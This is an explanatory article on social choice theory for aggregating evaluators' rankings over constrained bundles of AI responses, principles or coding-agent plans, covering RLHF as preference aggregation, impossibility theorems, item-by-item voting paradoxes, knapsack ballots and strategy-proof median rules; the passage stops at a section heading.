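# Aggregating human preference rankings over feasible bundles of AI outputs or plans

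## What are evaluators choosing between?

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces it to eighteenth-century France, where Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda defended rival ways of counting votes, and to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who gave the subject its modern form in the 1950s. The problem is familiar from elections, and AI developers face it whenever they ask more than one person how a system should behave and get different answers.

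The options that evaluators choose between are less obvious than those in an election. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) describes several possibilities for a language model. The options could be all possible settings of the model's internal parameters, but nobody could understand these well enough to rank them. They could be all possible responses to one prompt, or only a handful, which is what most developers show people in practice. They could also be probability distributions over responses, since a model's answers are partly random. Finally, each option could be a small set of responses, and the system would present the responses in the chosen set side by side.

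With that last option, evaluators choose a combination of things, as they do when they draw up a list of principles for a model to follow or approve the steps an AI agent will take on a computer. An item is one component that a combination may contain, such as a response, a principle or a step. A bundle is a set of items chosen together, and a plan is a bundle of steps. Usually some bundles are impossible or unacceptable from the start, and the rest make up the feasible set.

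### A coding agent with six possible plans

Suppose a team gives a coding agent a maintenance job on a project with a database. The agent always runs the tests. It may also do any of three other things: back up the database, delete old tables, and send the team a report. The only restriction is that it must back up the database before deleting tables.

Three optional steps give eight combinations. Two of them contain a deletion without a backup, with or without a report, and the restriction removes both. Six plans are left:

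- tests only
- tests and report
- tests and backup
- tests, backup and report
- tests, backup and deletion
- tests, backup, deletion and report

We can also get six by counting three possibilities for backup and deletion (neither, backup alone, or both), each with or without the report. In *Voting by Committees under Constraints*, Barberà, Massó and Neme (2005) work through an abstract case with the same structure, in which one object is always included, one requires another, and one can be freely included or left out.

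The rule about backups is a dependency: one item requires another. Three more kinds of constraint come up often.

An exclusion is a rule that two items cannot be in the same bundle. In Constitutional AI, a training method, people write a list of principles, the "constitution", and a model then criticises and revises responses using those principles. If one proposed principle is to always answer in English and another is to always answer in the user's language, a coherent list can include either or neither, so three of the four combinations are feasible.

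A capacity limit restricts how many items a bundle can contain. Conitzer and colleagues describe voting rules that pick a small, predetermined number of answers, which a system could show as bullet points to give the user a range of views. If the system must choose exactly three of ten candidate responses, 120 of the 1,024 possible sets are feasible.

Under a budget constraint, each item uses some of a limited resource, and the total may not exceed a set amount. Say the coding agent has 50 minutes and could run a slow test suite (30 minutes), search for security holes (40 minutes) or rewrite the documentation (20 minutes). It can do any one of these, or the slow tests and the documentation together, but no other pair. A budget differs from a capacity limit in that two small items may fit where two large ones don't.

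Real cases will mix these constraints, and there are others, such as a requirement that a constitution contain at least one principle about privacy. Barberà and colleagues' results cover feasible sets of any shape, because the results depend only on which bundles are feasible.

### Rankings, profiles and voting rules

A ranking is one evaluator's ordering of the feasible options from best to worst. It has to be complete, meaning the evaluator can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning an evaluator who puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. A profile is the list of all the evaluators' rankings. A voting rule takes a profile, or whatever part of it the ballots record, and returns a winner.

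Even in the small example, six plans can be ranked in 720 ways without ties, so three evaluators can produce about 373 million different profiles, and the rule must give a result for each one.

An evaluator can sometimes get a better result by misreporting her preferences. Suppose three evaluators vote by plurality, where each names one plan, the plan with the most votes wins, and ties go to the shortest plan. The first evaluator names tests only, and the second names tests and backup. The third wants the old tables gone, so her favourite is tests, backup and deletion. Her second choice is tests and backup, and her last is tests only. If she votes honestly, there is a three-way tie and tests only wins. If she names tests and backup instead, that plan wins by two votes to one, and she gets her second choice instead of her last. Conitzer and Walsh give an example with this structure in *Barriers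 to Manipulation in Voting*.

A voting rule is strategy-proof if no evaluator, in any profile, can submit a false ranking and get a winner she truly prefers to the one her honest ranking would have produced, with the others' rankings held fixed. This condition is demanding because one profitable lie by one evaluator in any of those 373 million profiles violates it.

Some philosophers and political scientists doubt that strategy-proofness is worth demanding. A voter who wants to exploit a rule needs to know a good deal about how others will vote and may need to do some hard computing, and there's arguably nothing wrong with voting for a compromise that one prefers to the likely alternative. Conitzer and Walsh answer that strategic voting causes several problems. A well-liked option can lose because everybody expects it to lose, people who know less about the other voters have less influence,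 and voters spend effort working out how to vote. Afterwards, nobody knows how popular the losing options were. This last problem matters a lot when developers collect votes to find out what people want, as they do when they train a model on human judgements.

### Two impossibility theorems

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that strategy-proofness is almost never available if evaluators may have any preferences whatever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem as a clash between five conditions. With at least two evaluators, no voting rule satisfies all of these:

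1. The rule accepts every logically possible profile of complete and transitive rankings.
2. It always returns exactly one winner.
3. At least three different options win under some profile or other.
4. It has no dictator, that is, no evaluator who in every profile gets an outcome at least as good, by that person's own ranking, as anything else the rule could ever select.
5. It is strategy-proof.

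The third condition concerns how many options can win, regardless of how many are on the ballot. Conitzer and Walsh use a slightly weaker version of the theorem, in which every option must be able to win. The difference matters a little for bundles, because a designer might prevent some feasible plan from ever winning. The theorem still applies as long as at least three plans can win.

A voting rule can be strategy-proof if one of the theorem's conditions is dropped. Majority voting between two options is strategy-proof, and so is a dictatorship, since the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else's ballot counts. Neither helps much when a team has six plans and its members disagree. The theorem shows that a voter can gain by lying in at least one case, but not how often such cases arise or how much damage the lies do.

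Arrow's theorem is older and concerns collective rankings rather than single winners. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), when there are more than two options, no method can turn every possible profile of evaluators' rankings into a complete and transitive collective ranking while meeting three conditions. The collective ranking must follow any strict preference that all evaluators share, its order of any two options must depend only on how the evaluators rank those two, and no evaluator's strict preferences may always prevail.

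Majority voting shows the kind of problem behind this. Suppose three evaluators rank three plans: tests only, a deletion plan (tests, backup and deletion), and a report plan (tests and report). The first evaluator ranks them in that order. The second ranks the deletion plan first, then the report plan, then tests only. The third ranks the report plan first, then tests only, then the deletion plan. Two of the three prefer tests only to the deletion plan, two prefer the deletion plan to the report plan, and two prefer the report plan to tests only, so the majority preferences form a cycle. None of the individual rankings is odd, since each evaluator could have reached theirs by giving every step a fixed value and adding up the values.

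### How the value of a bundle depends on its items

Gibbard and Satterthwaite's first condition, that a voting rule must accept every logically possible profile of rankings, suits candidates in an election better than it suits bundles. There's often no reason to expect a particular pattern in how people rank six politicians, but six plans made from the same few steps share parts, and someone who likes the report in one plan will probably like it in another. If evaluators could only ever have preferences with some such structure, a voting rule wouldn't need to meet this condition, and the theorem wouldn't directly apply.

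Two assumptions of this sort are common in research on voting over bundles. Preferences are additive if each item can be given a number so that the evaluator prefers one bundle to another exactly when its items' numbers have the higher total. An evaluator might give the backup −2 (it takes time and storage), the deletion 3 and the report 4. Backup and deletion together total 1 and doing neither totals 0, so she prefers doing both to doing neither.

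Additivity is quite a strong restriction. Of the 720 rankings of the six plans without ties, just 60 can come from adding up fixed values for the steps. (The three backup-and-deletion possibilities can be in any of six orders, the report can be good or bad, and for each of those twelve cases there are five ways in which the value of the report can compare with the gaps between the other three.)

Separable preferences are less restrictive than additive ones. Each item is either good or bad, and adding a good item always improves a bundle while adding a bad one always worsens it, whatever else the bundle contains. The size of the change may vary. Every additive preference is separable. With two items and no ties, every separable preference is also additive, but with three items some are not.

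Suppose a second evaluator agrees with the first about the backup (−2) and the report (4) but thinks deleting old tables is worth much more if the team hears about it. She values the deletion at 3 in a plan that has a report and at 1 in a plan without one. The table gives both evaluators' values for the six plans.

| What the agent does besides the tests | Additive evaluator | Separable but not additive evaluator |
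|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Report | 4 | 4 |
| Backup | −2 | −2 |
| Backup, report | 2 | 2 |
| Backup, deletion | 1 | −1 |
| Backup, deletion, report | 5 | 5 |

The second evaluator always dislikes the backup and always likes the deletion and the report, so her preferences are separable. But no fixed values for the three steps can reproduce her ranking. She prefers all three steps to the report alone, so the values of the backup and the deletion would have to add up to more than zero. She also prefers doing nothing to doing the backup and the deletion, so the same sum would have to be less than zero.

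This pattern comes from Barberà and colleagues. Although the two columns differ in only one row, the difference matters when some bundles are infeasible. When every bundle is feasible, the same family of strategy-proof rules works for both additive and separable preferences. Under constraints, there are far fewer strategy-proof rules for separable preferences than for additive ones.

Many sensible people have preferences that are neither separable nor additive. Someone might want a report if the agent has deleted something but otherwise find it a nuisance, so whether the report is good depends on the rest of the plan. Such preferences must be common for agents' plans, where the value of one step often depends on another. Separability, and even more so additivity, is better treated as an assumption that makes some theorems possible than as a description of how people judge plans.

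The second evaluator's favourite among all eight combinations is the deletion and the report with no backup, which is worth 7 to her but is infeasible. Her best feasible bundle is all three steps, worth 5. An honest vote for one's best feasible bundle when one's favourite is infeasible is called a second-best ballot, although that bundle may be third or tenth on the evaluator's full list. Economists also use "second best" in another sense when they design institutions. A second-best rule is the voting rule that produces the highest welfare among all the rules that satisfy some stated honesty requirement, such as strategy-proofness. A second-best ballot can occur without a second-best rule, and vice versa.

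### Training on human feedback as a vote

In most AI development nobody holds an election at all. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to adjust a language model to people's judgements, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe its usual stages. A model that has already learned from large amounts of text produces pairs of responses to prompts. People, called labellers in this setting, mark the response in each pair that they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a function $r$ that gives every prompt and response a score, by assuming that the labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y$ and $y'$, the probability that a labeller prefers $y$ is

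$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Developers fit the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the last stage, they train the language model's policy, its rule for choosing an output in each situation, to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

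The Bradley–Terry model makes good sense if there is one right set of scores and labellers sometimes slip. It's less clear what the scores mean if labellers want different things. Suppose that 60% of the recorded choices favour response A over response B. Taken on its own, this comparison gives A a lead of about 0.41 points. All the labellers could lean slightly towards A and waver, or 60% of them could firmly want A and the other 40% firmly want B. The data and scores are the same in both cases, but in the second, A's lead measures the size of a majority, and the 40% have been outvoted without being told that their choices would count as votes.

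Halpern and colleagues count reward fitting as a method of preference aggregation whenever labellers really disagree, because one score per response then has to represent many conflicting rankings. Any procedure that produces this score must determine whose view prevails and by how much. Conitzer and colleagues call the result a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". Under idealised conditions, reward fitting orders responses as the Borda count would, a voting rule that scores each option by adding up how many others each evaluator ranks below it.

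Later training can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. In the idealised optimum that Halpern and colleagues derive, training multiplies the model's odds of giving A rather than B by $e^{\beta g}$, where $g$ is A's lead in score and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high scores. With the 60–40 split and $\beta = 10$, the multiplier is about 58.

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists the main differences between collecting labellers' preferences and holding an election. Voters can rank every candidate on a short, fixed list, whereas each labeller sees only a few pairs from an endless supply of possible responses. Different labellers see different pairs, and the labellers may not resemble the people who will use the system. An election also ends with one or a few winners, but a reward model has to score responses that no labeller has seen, so it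 must extrapolate from the labellers' choices as well as aggregate them.

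## Should evaluators judge items or whole bundles?

A labeller in RLHF sees two complete responses and picks one. The choice provides at most one bit of information and doesn't show which part of the responses led to it. A group that needs to agree on a bundle could ask its members for much more information.

The most complete ballot is a ranking of every feasible bundle. If a system must show three of ten candidate responses, there are 120 possible bundles, which an evaluator can rank in 120! different orders. Identifying one of those orders takes $\log_2(120!)$ bits, or about 660.5. Each comparison of two bundles gives at most one bit, so an evaluator could need 661 of the 7,140 possible comparisons even if a computer chose each pair perfectly.

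Hardly anyone would fill in such a ballot. The table lists some shorter ballots for the same task and the maximum information each can carry.

| Ballot | Bits, at most | What it leaves out |
|---|---:|---|
| Ranking of all 120 bundles | 660 | How strong the preferences are |
| One comparison of two bundles | 1 | The other 118 bundles |
| Yes or no to each of the ten items | 10 | How much each item matters, and how items combine |
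| Ranking of the ten items | 22 | How items combine |
| Best feasible bundle | 7 | The second choice and everything below it |

A short ballot does no harm if the missing information is easy to infer. When preferences are additive and the only constraint is that the bundle has three items, an evaluator's best bundle is her three favourite items, so a ranking of the items is enough to identify it. But we can't tell from that ranking whether she values her first and fourth items together more than her second and third.

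### When item-by-item majorities break a constraint

The simplest way to count votes on items is to include every item that more than half of the evaluators vote for. Suppose there is room for only two of three items, x, y and z, and three evaluators vote for {x, y}, {y, z} and {x, z}. Each ballot is feasible, but every item wins by two votes to one, so the rule selects all three items, which is one too many.

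An organiser could accept items in order of popularity until there is no room left, but here all three are equally popular, so the tie-break would decide the result. Trimming can be awkward even without a tie. *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (Gelauff and Goel, 2024) gives the example of a city with $100 to spend whose most popular project costs $70, the next $50 and the third $30. After funding the first, the city could pay for part of the second, skip to the third, or keep the remaining $30, and the votes don't determine which it should do.

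The coding agent's rule about backups never causes this problem. Every feasible plan with a deletion also includes a backup, so everyone who votes for the deletion also votes for the backup. The backup gets at least as many votes as the deletion, so it has a majority whenever the deletion does.

Leaving ties aside, majority decisions on individual items satisfy any constraint that concerns only two items at a time. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, so for any two majority decisions, at least one person's ballot contains both. Since that ballot is feasible, the two decisions are compatible. This covers the two constitutional principles that exclude each other and the earlier example of the 50-minute budget, which rules out only two particular pairs of tasks and any plan containing either pair.

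A limit of two items out of three is different, because it allows any pair and rules out only all three together. Voting on each item separately can also select too few items. Suppose a constitution needs at least one of three privacy principles, and each of three evaluators votes for a different one. Each principle then loses by two votes to one, and the constitution ends up with none of them.

### Winning combinations that nobody voted for

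A feasible result can still be odd. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that when people vote yes or no on each of three propositions, the winning combination can be the one that received the fewest votes of the eight possible.

In an example from a preprint by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker on the same paradox, 13 voters each choose a Democrat (D) or a Republican (R) for president, senator and representative. Three voters choose DDD, three RDR and three RRD. One voter each chooses DDR, DRD, DRR and RRR. RDD wins by seven votes to six for each office, although it is the only combination that nobody chose. Scarsini (1998) shows in *A strong paradox of multiple elections* that all the combinations sufficiently close to the winner can have no votes either.

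Brams and his co-authors also found a real case. In November 1990, Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions, and none of the roughly 1.8 million ballots in Los Angeles County matched the county's own result on all of them. But 28 yes-or-no questions can be answered in about 268 million ways, so more than 99% of the combinations must have received no votes. Three environmental bond measures on the same ballot are better evidence. Majorities in the county approved two and rejected one. Fewer than 6% of voters had chosen that combination, making it the fifth most common of the eight possible, while 26% had voted for all three bonds and 25% against all three.

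A combination that nobody chose may be everyone's second choice, but it can also be very bad, even with additive preferences. Suppose an agent can take any of three optional steps. Each of three evaluators values two of the steps at 1 and the third at −5, and each dislikes a different step. Every step wins by two votes to one, but the resulting plan is worth −3 to each evaluator, so all three would have preferred that the agent take none of the steps.

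Counting votes item by item assumes how each person ranks whole bundles. Brams and colleagues prove that, with three items, the winner is the bundle with the highest total if each ballot gives 3 points to the bundle it names, 1 point to each bundle that differs from it in one item, −1 to each that differs in two, and −3 to its exact opposite. This is a kind of Borda count, but the voters never supplied the rankings. In the example of the hated steps, the full set of steps differs from each evaluator's favourite by one item, so it gets 1 point from each of them, even though they all rank it fifth out of eight.

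Pairwise comparisons of whole plans don't avoid the problem, because each comparison can be treated as a yes-or-no item. Transitivity then constrains three items at once, and majorities can violate it even when no individual does, as in the cycle among three plans in the previous section. Brams and his co-authors conclude that every such cycle is a case of their paradox. They illustrate it with votes in the US House of Representatives in 1846 on banning slavery in land acquired from Mexico. According to a later reconstruction of 172 members' preferences, majorities preferred funding the negotiations with the ban to funding them without it (93 to 79), funding them without the ban to doing nothing (about 130 to 42), and doing nothing to funding them with the ban (107 to 65).

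One remedy is to put whole combinations on the ballot and let people rank them or approve as many as they like. Brams and his co-authors favour something like this for referendums and legislatures, but they warn that ranking becomes a burden with more than about eight combinations, the number that three yes-or-no items produce.

### Letting one answer depend on another

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a compromise between voting on items and ranking bundles. The evaluator first says which items affect her preferences about which others. Then, for each item, she gives her preference under every combination of outcomes for the items that affect it, with everything else held the same.

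Take someone who wants a report if the agent has deleted something but otherwise finds reports a nuisance. Suppose the agent makes a backup in any case, and she would like the deletion with or without a report. Her CP-net has three lines:

- a deletion is better than no deletion
- if there is a deletion, a report is better than no report
- if there is no deletion, no report is better than a report

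These lines determine her whole ranking of the four plans. She ranks the deletion with a report first, then the deletion alone, then neither, then a report alone.

With ten items, each depending on at most one other and no circular dependencies, a CP-net needs at most 19 lines. The reduction in length shrinks quickly as items depend on more of the others, since an item that depends on five others needs 32 lines by itself.

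The main weakness of CP-nets is that they often leave two bundles unranked. In the previous section's table, the separable evaluator dislikes the backup and likes the deletion and the report, so her CP-net has one line for each step. Her favourite combination is the deletion and the report without a backup, which the constraint forbids. Her best remaining plan is either the report alone or all three steps. The larger plan adds the deletion, which she likes, and the backup, which she dislikes, but the CP-net doesn't record which matters more to her. So a CP-net can fail to identify an evaluator's best feasible bundle when her favourite is infeasible.

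In sequential voting, the group decides one item at a time and announces each result before the next vote. Voters don't need to fill in conditional ballots, because they already know the earlier results when they vote on an item. This works well if the items can be ordered so that everyone's opinion about each item depends only on the items before it.

Voting on items in a bad order can leave a group with a worse plan even if its members agree about everything. Suppose three evaluators all share the separable evaluator's values. If they vote on the report first, they approve it. They then approve the deletion, along with the backup it requires, because this raises the plan's value from 4 to 5. Now suppose they start with the backup, which seems natural because the agent has to do it first. A backup by itself makes any plan worse. If they reject it for that reason, the deletion becomes impossible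 and they end up with the report alone, worth 4. They could avoid this by looking ahead to the later votes, but then they would have to predict the results, which voting in sequence was meant to spare them.

If people disagree, the order of voting can determine which bundle wins. In the example with room for two of x, y and z, the first two items to come up each pass by two votes to one and fill the bundle, so whoever sets the order chooses which item to leave out.

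Voting in sequence also doesn't guarantee a combination with much direct support. Brams and colleagues describe the House's votes on the Revenue Act of 1932, in which members first voted to remove a sales tax, then rejected an income tax, and then voted to add an excise tax. Only 38 members had voted this way on all three motions, so the combination ranked fifth of the eight possible.

### Knapsack ballots in city elections

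Most of the evidence on how people cope with ballots for bundles comes from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how their local government should spend part of its money. Many cities use K-approval, where each voter votes for at most K projects, whatever they cost. The city then funds projects from most votes to fewest until the money runs out.

Goel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019) object in *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* that K-approval gives voters no way to weigh costs. For example, a city might have $300 to spend and three possible projects, A, B and C, which cost $300, $200 and $100. A is the best single project, but B and C together are better than A. A voter who may pick only one project will pick A, and the city will spend the whole budget on it.

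Their alternative is the knapsack ballot, on which each voter chooses their favourite set of projects that fits the budget. The votes are still counted item by item. In the version that allows partial funding, the organiser treats every dollar of every project as a separate item and funds the dollars with the most votes. If three voters split a $10 budget among three projects as (4, 5, 1), (3, 5, 2) and (0, 0, 10), the result is (3, 5, 2).

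Goel and colleagues tested the idea with data from seven elections in US cities. In four of them, voters cast an official K-approval ballot and could then fill in an optional knapsack ballot. In all four, winning projects cost less on average under the knapsack ballot. Their average cost fell from 18% to 14% of the budget in one New York council district, from 20% to 12% in another, from 27% to 18% in Boston, and from 15% to 10% in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

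The knapsack ballot was also fairly quick. In Boston in 2015, with ten projects, the median voter took 61 seconds to complete the K-approval ballot and 70 seconds to complete the knapsack ballot. In Cambridge, with 23 projects, the median times were 213 seconds for K-approval and 115 for the knapsack. These comparisons favor the knapsack, because people had already read about the projects for their official vote, and only 7% of voters in Boston and 30% in Cambridge completed the knapsack ballot. But when Boston made the knapsack its official ballot in 2016, again with ten projects, the median time was 86 seconds.

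Other volunteers saw four random pairs of projects and said which project in each pair gave the community more benefit per dollar. The median time for all four pairs was 14 seconds in Boston and 53 seconds in Cambridge. At those speeds, the 661 comparisons needed to rank 120 bundles would take between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. Comparing bundles is surely slower than comparing single projects.

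Goel and colleagues used these comparisons to check the winners. For each ballot format, they compared a dollar it had funded with a dollar it hadn't, and scored the format by subtracting the share of voters who disagreed with that choice from the share who agreed. The knapsack scored 0.26 against 0.20 for K-approval in Boston, and 0.40 against 0.30 in Cambridge. The Cambridge gap is much larger than the reported standard errors of about 0.02. The Boston result is weak because the standard errors there are nearly as large as the gap.

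A larger data set from the same Stanford platform supports the finding about costs. Gelauff and Goel published ballots from 124 official votes and from 38 research votes in which people filled in a second kind of ballot on the same projects. In most elections, people chose significantly more expensive projects with K-approval than with the knapsack, though in a few the difference was significant in the opposite direction. Voters took longer on more complicated ballots but were no more likely to give up. That is encouraging for ballots with ten or twenty items, but we can't infer from it how people would handle a list of 120 bundles.

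### What a single best bundle leaves out

Cheaper winners aren't necessarily better, and Goel and colleagues don't claim they are. *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting* (Benadè, Procaccia and colleagues, journal version 2021) compares ballots by how much welfare a group might lose by relying on them. It assumes that each voter has additive preferences and that her values for all the projects sum to 1. It measures the loss by distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare of the option a rule picks, across all the values that voters with those ballots might have. The paper scores each kind of ballot by the distortion of the best possible rule for counting it.

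The knapsack ballot does very badly on this test. Suppose 100 voters choose among ten projects that each cost the whole budget, and each project gets ten votes. The ballots give no reason to prefer any project. But perhaps the ten people who voted for project A value nothing else, while each of the other 90 splits their value evenly between A and the project they voted for. If each voter's values sum to 1, A is worth 55 in total and every other project is worth 5. Picking a project at random achieves 10 on average, less than a fifth of what was possible. Any deterministic rule could pick a project worth 5.

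The next table summarises the results for $m$ projects, ignoring constant factors.

| Ballot | Distortion if the counting rule may use chance | Distortion if it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | $m$ | at least $2^m/\sqrt{m}$ |
| Ranking by value | between $\sqrt{m}$ and $\sqrt{m}\log m$ | $m^2$ |
| Ranking by value per dollar | between $\sqrt{m}$ and $\sqrt{m}\log m$ | unlimited |
| Threshold approval | at most $\log^2 m$ | at most $m^2$ |

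On a threshold approval ballot, people approve every project whose value to them is above a stated level. For instance, the organiser might ask them to imagine dividing 1,000 points among the projects and tick each one that would get at least 100. The figure in the middle column holds only if the organiser draws the level at random. The figure on the right holds for a level of $1/m$, while any level above $1/(m-1)$ makes the distortion unlimited. Picking one project at random, without reading any ballots, also guarantees a distortion of $m$, so in the worst case knapsack ballots are about as useful as no ballots.

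Goel and colleagues prove that knapsack voting with partial funding maximises welfare, which seems to contradict this. The two groups make different assumptions about what voters value. Goel and colleagues measure a voter's satisfaction by how many dollars of the outcome match her own ballot. Each vote for a dollar is then a unit of welfare, so funding the most popular dollars must maximise the total. They also derive results about honest voting from this assumption. Benadè and colleagues reply that a voter will usually get some value from projects that didn't fit into her knapsack.

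This is surely right about most voters. It also matters for plans and sets of responses, where someone's second-best bundle may be nearly as good as her best. In the example with 100 voters, also asking each person for a second choice would have shown that A was popular.

Worst cases may also be rare. Benadè and colleagues drew groups of five to ten voters from the Boston elections of 2015 and 2016 and simulated random values that fitted their real ballots. Under the researchers' own deterministic counting rules, groups lost only about 2% to 3% of the achievable welfare. Threshold approval did best, and knapsack ballots consistently did worse than the others. The values were simulated, though, and the researchers tuned the approval threshold on separate data, which they acknowledge probably gave that ballot an edge. *Submodular Participatory Budgeting* (2024) extends the theory to preferences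 in which a project adds less value the more the bundle already contains.

Benadè and colleagues didn't study how hard the ballots are to fill in, and threshold approval has done less well in experiments with people. *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (2023), by Fairstein, Benadè and Gal, used projects from real elections and placed them on a city map. Threshold approval did not stand out in its results as it had in the earlier simulations. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) describes an unpublished experiment by Benadè and others in which 1,200 online workers each used one of six ballots. Picking up to five projects was the quickest. People also gave high ratings to a ballot on which they divided 100 points among the projects, even though it took them longer. It was the only one of the six that let them show directly how much more they cared about one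 project than another.

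## What if an evaluator's favourite bundle is infeasible?

On a knapsack ballot, a voter whose favourite set of projects costs too much has to name another one. Any ballot that accepts only feasible bundles puts some voters in this position. An honest voter then names her favourite feasible bundle, but the result can be her worst feasible bundle when a false vote would have given her a better one.

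### A deciding vote for an unwanted backup

We can return to the coding agent and leave out the report, since the vote on it doesn't affect the other two steps. The agent can do neither step, only make a backup, or make a backup and delete the old tables. Three evaluators, Ruth, Omar and Ines, each vote for one of these plans, and the agent takes every step that appears in at least two of the plans they voted for.

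Like the additive evaluator in the first section, Ruth values the deletion at 3 and the backup at −2. Her favourite plan is to delete without a backup, which the constraint forbids. Of the feasible plans, doing both steps is worth 1 to her, doing neither is worth 0, and doing only the backup is worth −2, so her honest vote is for both steps. Omar votes for only the backup, and Ines for doing neither.

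The backup wins two votes to one and the deletion loses two to one, so the agent makes a backup and deletes nothing, which is worth −2 to Ruth. If she had voted for neither step, only Omar would have voted for the backup, so the agent would have taken neither step and she would have got 0.

Ruth cast the deciding vote for the backup, a step she dislikes, only because the deletion requires it, but her vote counts the same as Omar's. Ines doesn't want the backup either, so two of the three evaluators prefer doing nothing to the winning plan.

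### Single peaks and the median

We can put the three plans on a line in order of length: neither, backup, both. A ranking is single-peaked on this line if it has one best plan and the plans get worse as we move away from it in either direction. Ruth values the plans at 0, −2 and 1, in that order. Her values dip in the middle, so her ranking isn't single-peaked.

An additive evaluator ranks the backup-only plan last only if her favourite bundle is infeasible. Suppose she values the backup at $b$ and the deletion at $d$. Then doing neither is worth $0$, the backup alone is worth $b$, and both together are worth $b + d$. The backup alone is the worst of these only if $b$ is negative and $d$ is positive, and an evaluator with those values would most like a deletion without a backup, which is infeasible. Leaving ties aside, $b$ and $d$ have four possible combinations of signs.

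| Backup | Deletion | Favourite | Ranking of the feasible plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked | Liked | Both | Both, backup, neither |
| Liked | Disliked | Backup | Backup first, the others in either order |
| Disliked | Disliked | Neither | Neither, backup, both |
| Disliked | Liked | Deletion alone (infeasible) | Backup last, the others in either order |

The first three rows are all single-peaked, so every additive evaluator whose favourite is feasible has single-peaked preferences here.

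This matters because majority voting on each step always picks the median, the middle of the three votes on the line. The backup passes if at least two evaluators vote for the middle or longest plan, and the deletion passes if at least two vote for the longest. If one evaluator votes for neither step, one for the backup alone and one for both, the median is the backup alone.

Under a median rule, an evaluator with single-peaked preferences never gains by lying. Suppose the result is shorter than her favourite plan. Her vote is already on the longer side of the result, so changing it can only leave the result unchanged or make the plan shorter, which she likes less. The same argument applies if the result is longer than her favourite. When Ruth switches her vote to neither step, she also pushes the result further from her best feasible plan, but she gains only because she prefers the far end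 of the line to the middle.

In *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives*, Barberà presents Hervé Moulin's 1980 theorem that, for single-peaked preferences on a line, the strategy-proof rules are exactly the generalised medians. These include the ordinary median and rules that favour one end, such as always choosing the lowest vote. In the backup example, the agent would follow the lowest vote if each step needed everyone's support.

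The median is also a good compromise when preferences are single-peaked. Nehring and Puppe point out in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice* that, with three voters, it wins a majority vote against each voter's favourite. With Ruth's preferences, this fails too. The backup is the median of the three votes, but it loses to doing nothing by two votes to one.

### Assuming that every favourite is feasible

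*Voting under constraints* (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 1997) extended the median principle to constrained choices with many dimensions. For bundles, each item is a dimension. A bundle lies between two others if it contains everything they have in common and nothing that both lack. An evaluator's preferences are single-peaked in this wider sense if, for any bundle X, she prefers every other bundle between X and her favourite to X. Additive preferences are always single-peaked in this sense, because each step from X towards the favourite either adds an item she likes or removes one she dislikes.

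Barberà states the 1997 result for evaluators who have single-peaked preferences and whose favourite is feasible. For them, a rule under which every feasible option can win is strategy-proof exactly when it is a generalised median with the intersection property, which guarantees a feasible result. Majority voting on the backup and the deletion meets these conditions, so Ruth would have no reason to lie if her favourite were feasible.

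In 2005 Barberà and colleagues criticised their own earlier work for making the "strong assumption" that every agent's favourite is feasible. They objected that this is sometimes unrealistic and that it makes the admissible preferences depend on which bundles are feasible. For example, if the team dropped its rule about backups, Ruth's preferences would become admissible even though they hadn't changed.

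The assumption is especially implausible when a constraint excludes most bundles. Suppose a system must show exactly three of ten responses, and an evaluator is equally likely to like or dislike each one, independently of the rest. She likes exactly three with probability 120/1,024, or about 12%. In the other 88% of cases, her favourite set has the wrong size.

*Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes* (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 1999) identifies the preferences for which no evaluator can gain by voting dishonestly under a given generalised median rule. The condition uses each evaluator's best feasible option rather than her overall favourite. If an option can still win after she votes honestly, and it lies between her best feasible option and another feasible option, she must prefer it to that other option. This version of the theorem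 assumes that every evaluator has some influence at every point on each dimension. Ruth's preferences fail the condition because the backup alone can still win after she votes for both steps, and it lies between both and neither, but she likes it less than neither.

### Two tasks and a unanimity rule

The same problem arises when two items exclude each other. In the earlier example with a 50-minute budget, the agent has time for either the slow tests or the search for security holes, but not both. Suppose these are the only tasks on the ballot and the agent does a task only if all three evaluators vote for it.

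Ruth values the tests at 3 and the search at 2. She would prefer both, but there isn't time, so she honestly votes for the tests. Omar and Ines vote for the search. Neither task gets the three votes it needs, so the agent does nothing and Ruth gets 0. If she votes for the search instead, it wins unanimously and she gets 2. This is Example 2 of Barberà and colleagues, with tasks in place of their abstract objects.

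With the options ordered as "tests", "nothing" and "search", Ruth's values are 3, 0 and 2, so they dip in the middle again. A unanimity rule can leave someone like Ruth with her least preferred option, however cautious the rule seems, because nothing is done without everyone's consent.

A lower threshold doesn't solve the problem. If two votes are enough, the search wins here without anyone lying. But suppose Omar votes for the search and Ines votes for doing nothing. Then the agent does nothing if Ruth votes honestly, but does the search, which she prefers, if she votes for it. If one vote is enough, the agent may have to do both tasks, which it doesn't have time for. So with three evaluators, no single threshold for the two tasks both keeps to the budget and ensures that nobody gains by lying. The next section explains which other rules do.

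### Second-best ballots and tactical compromise

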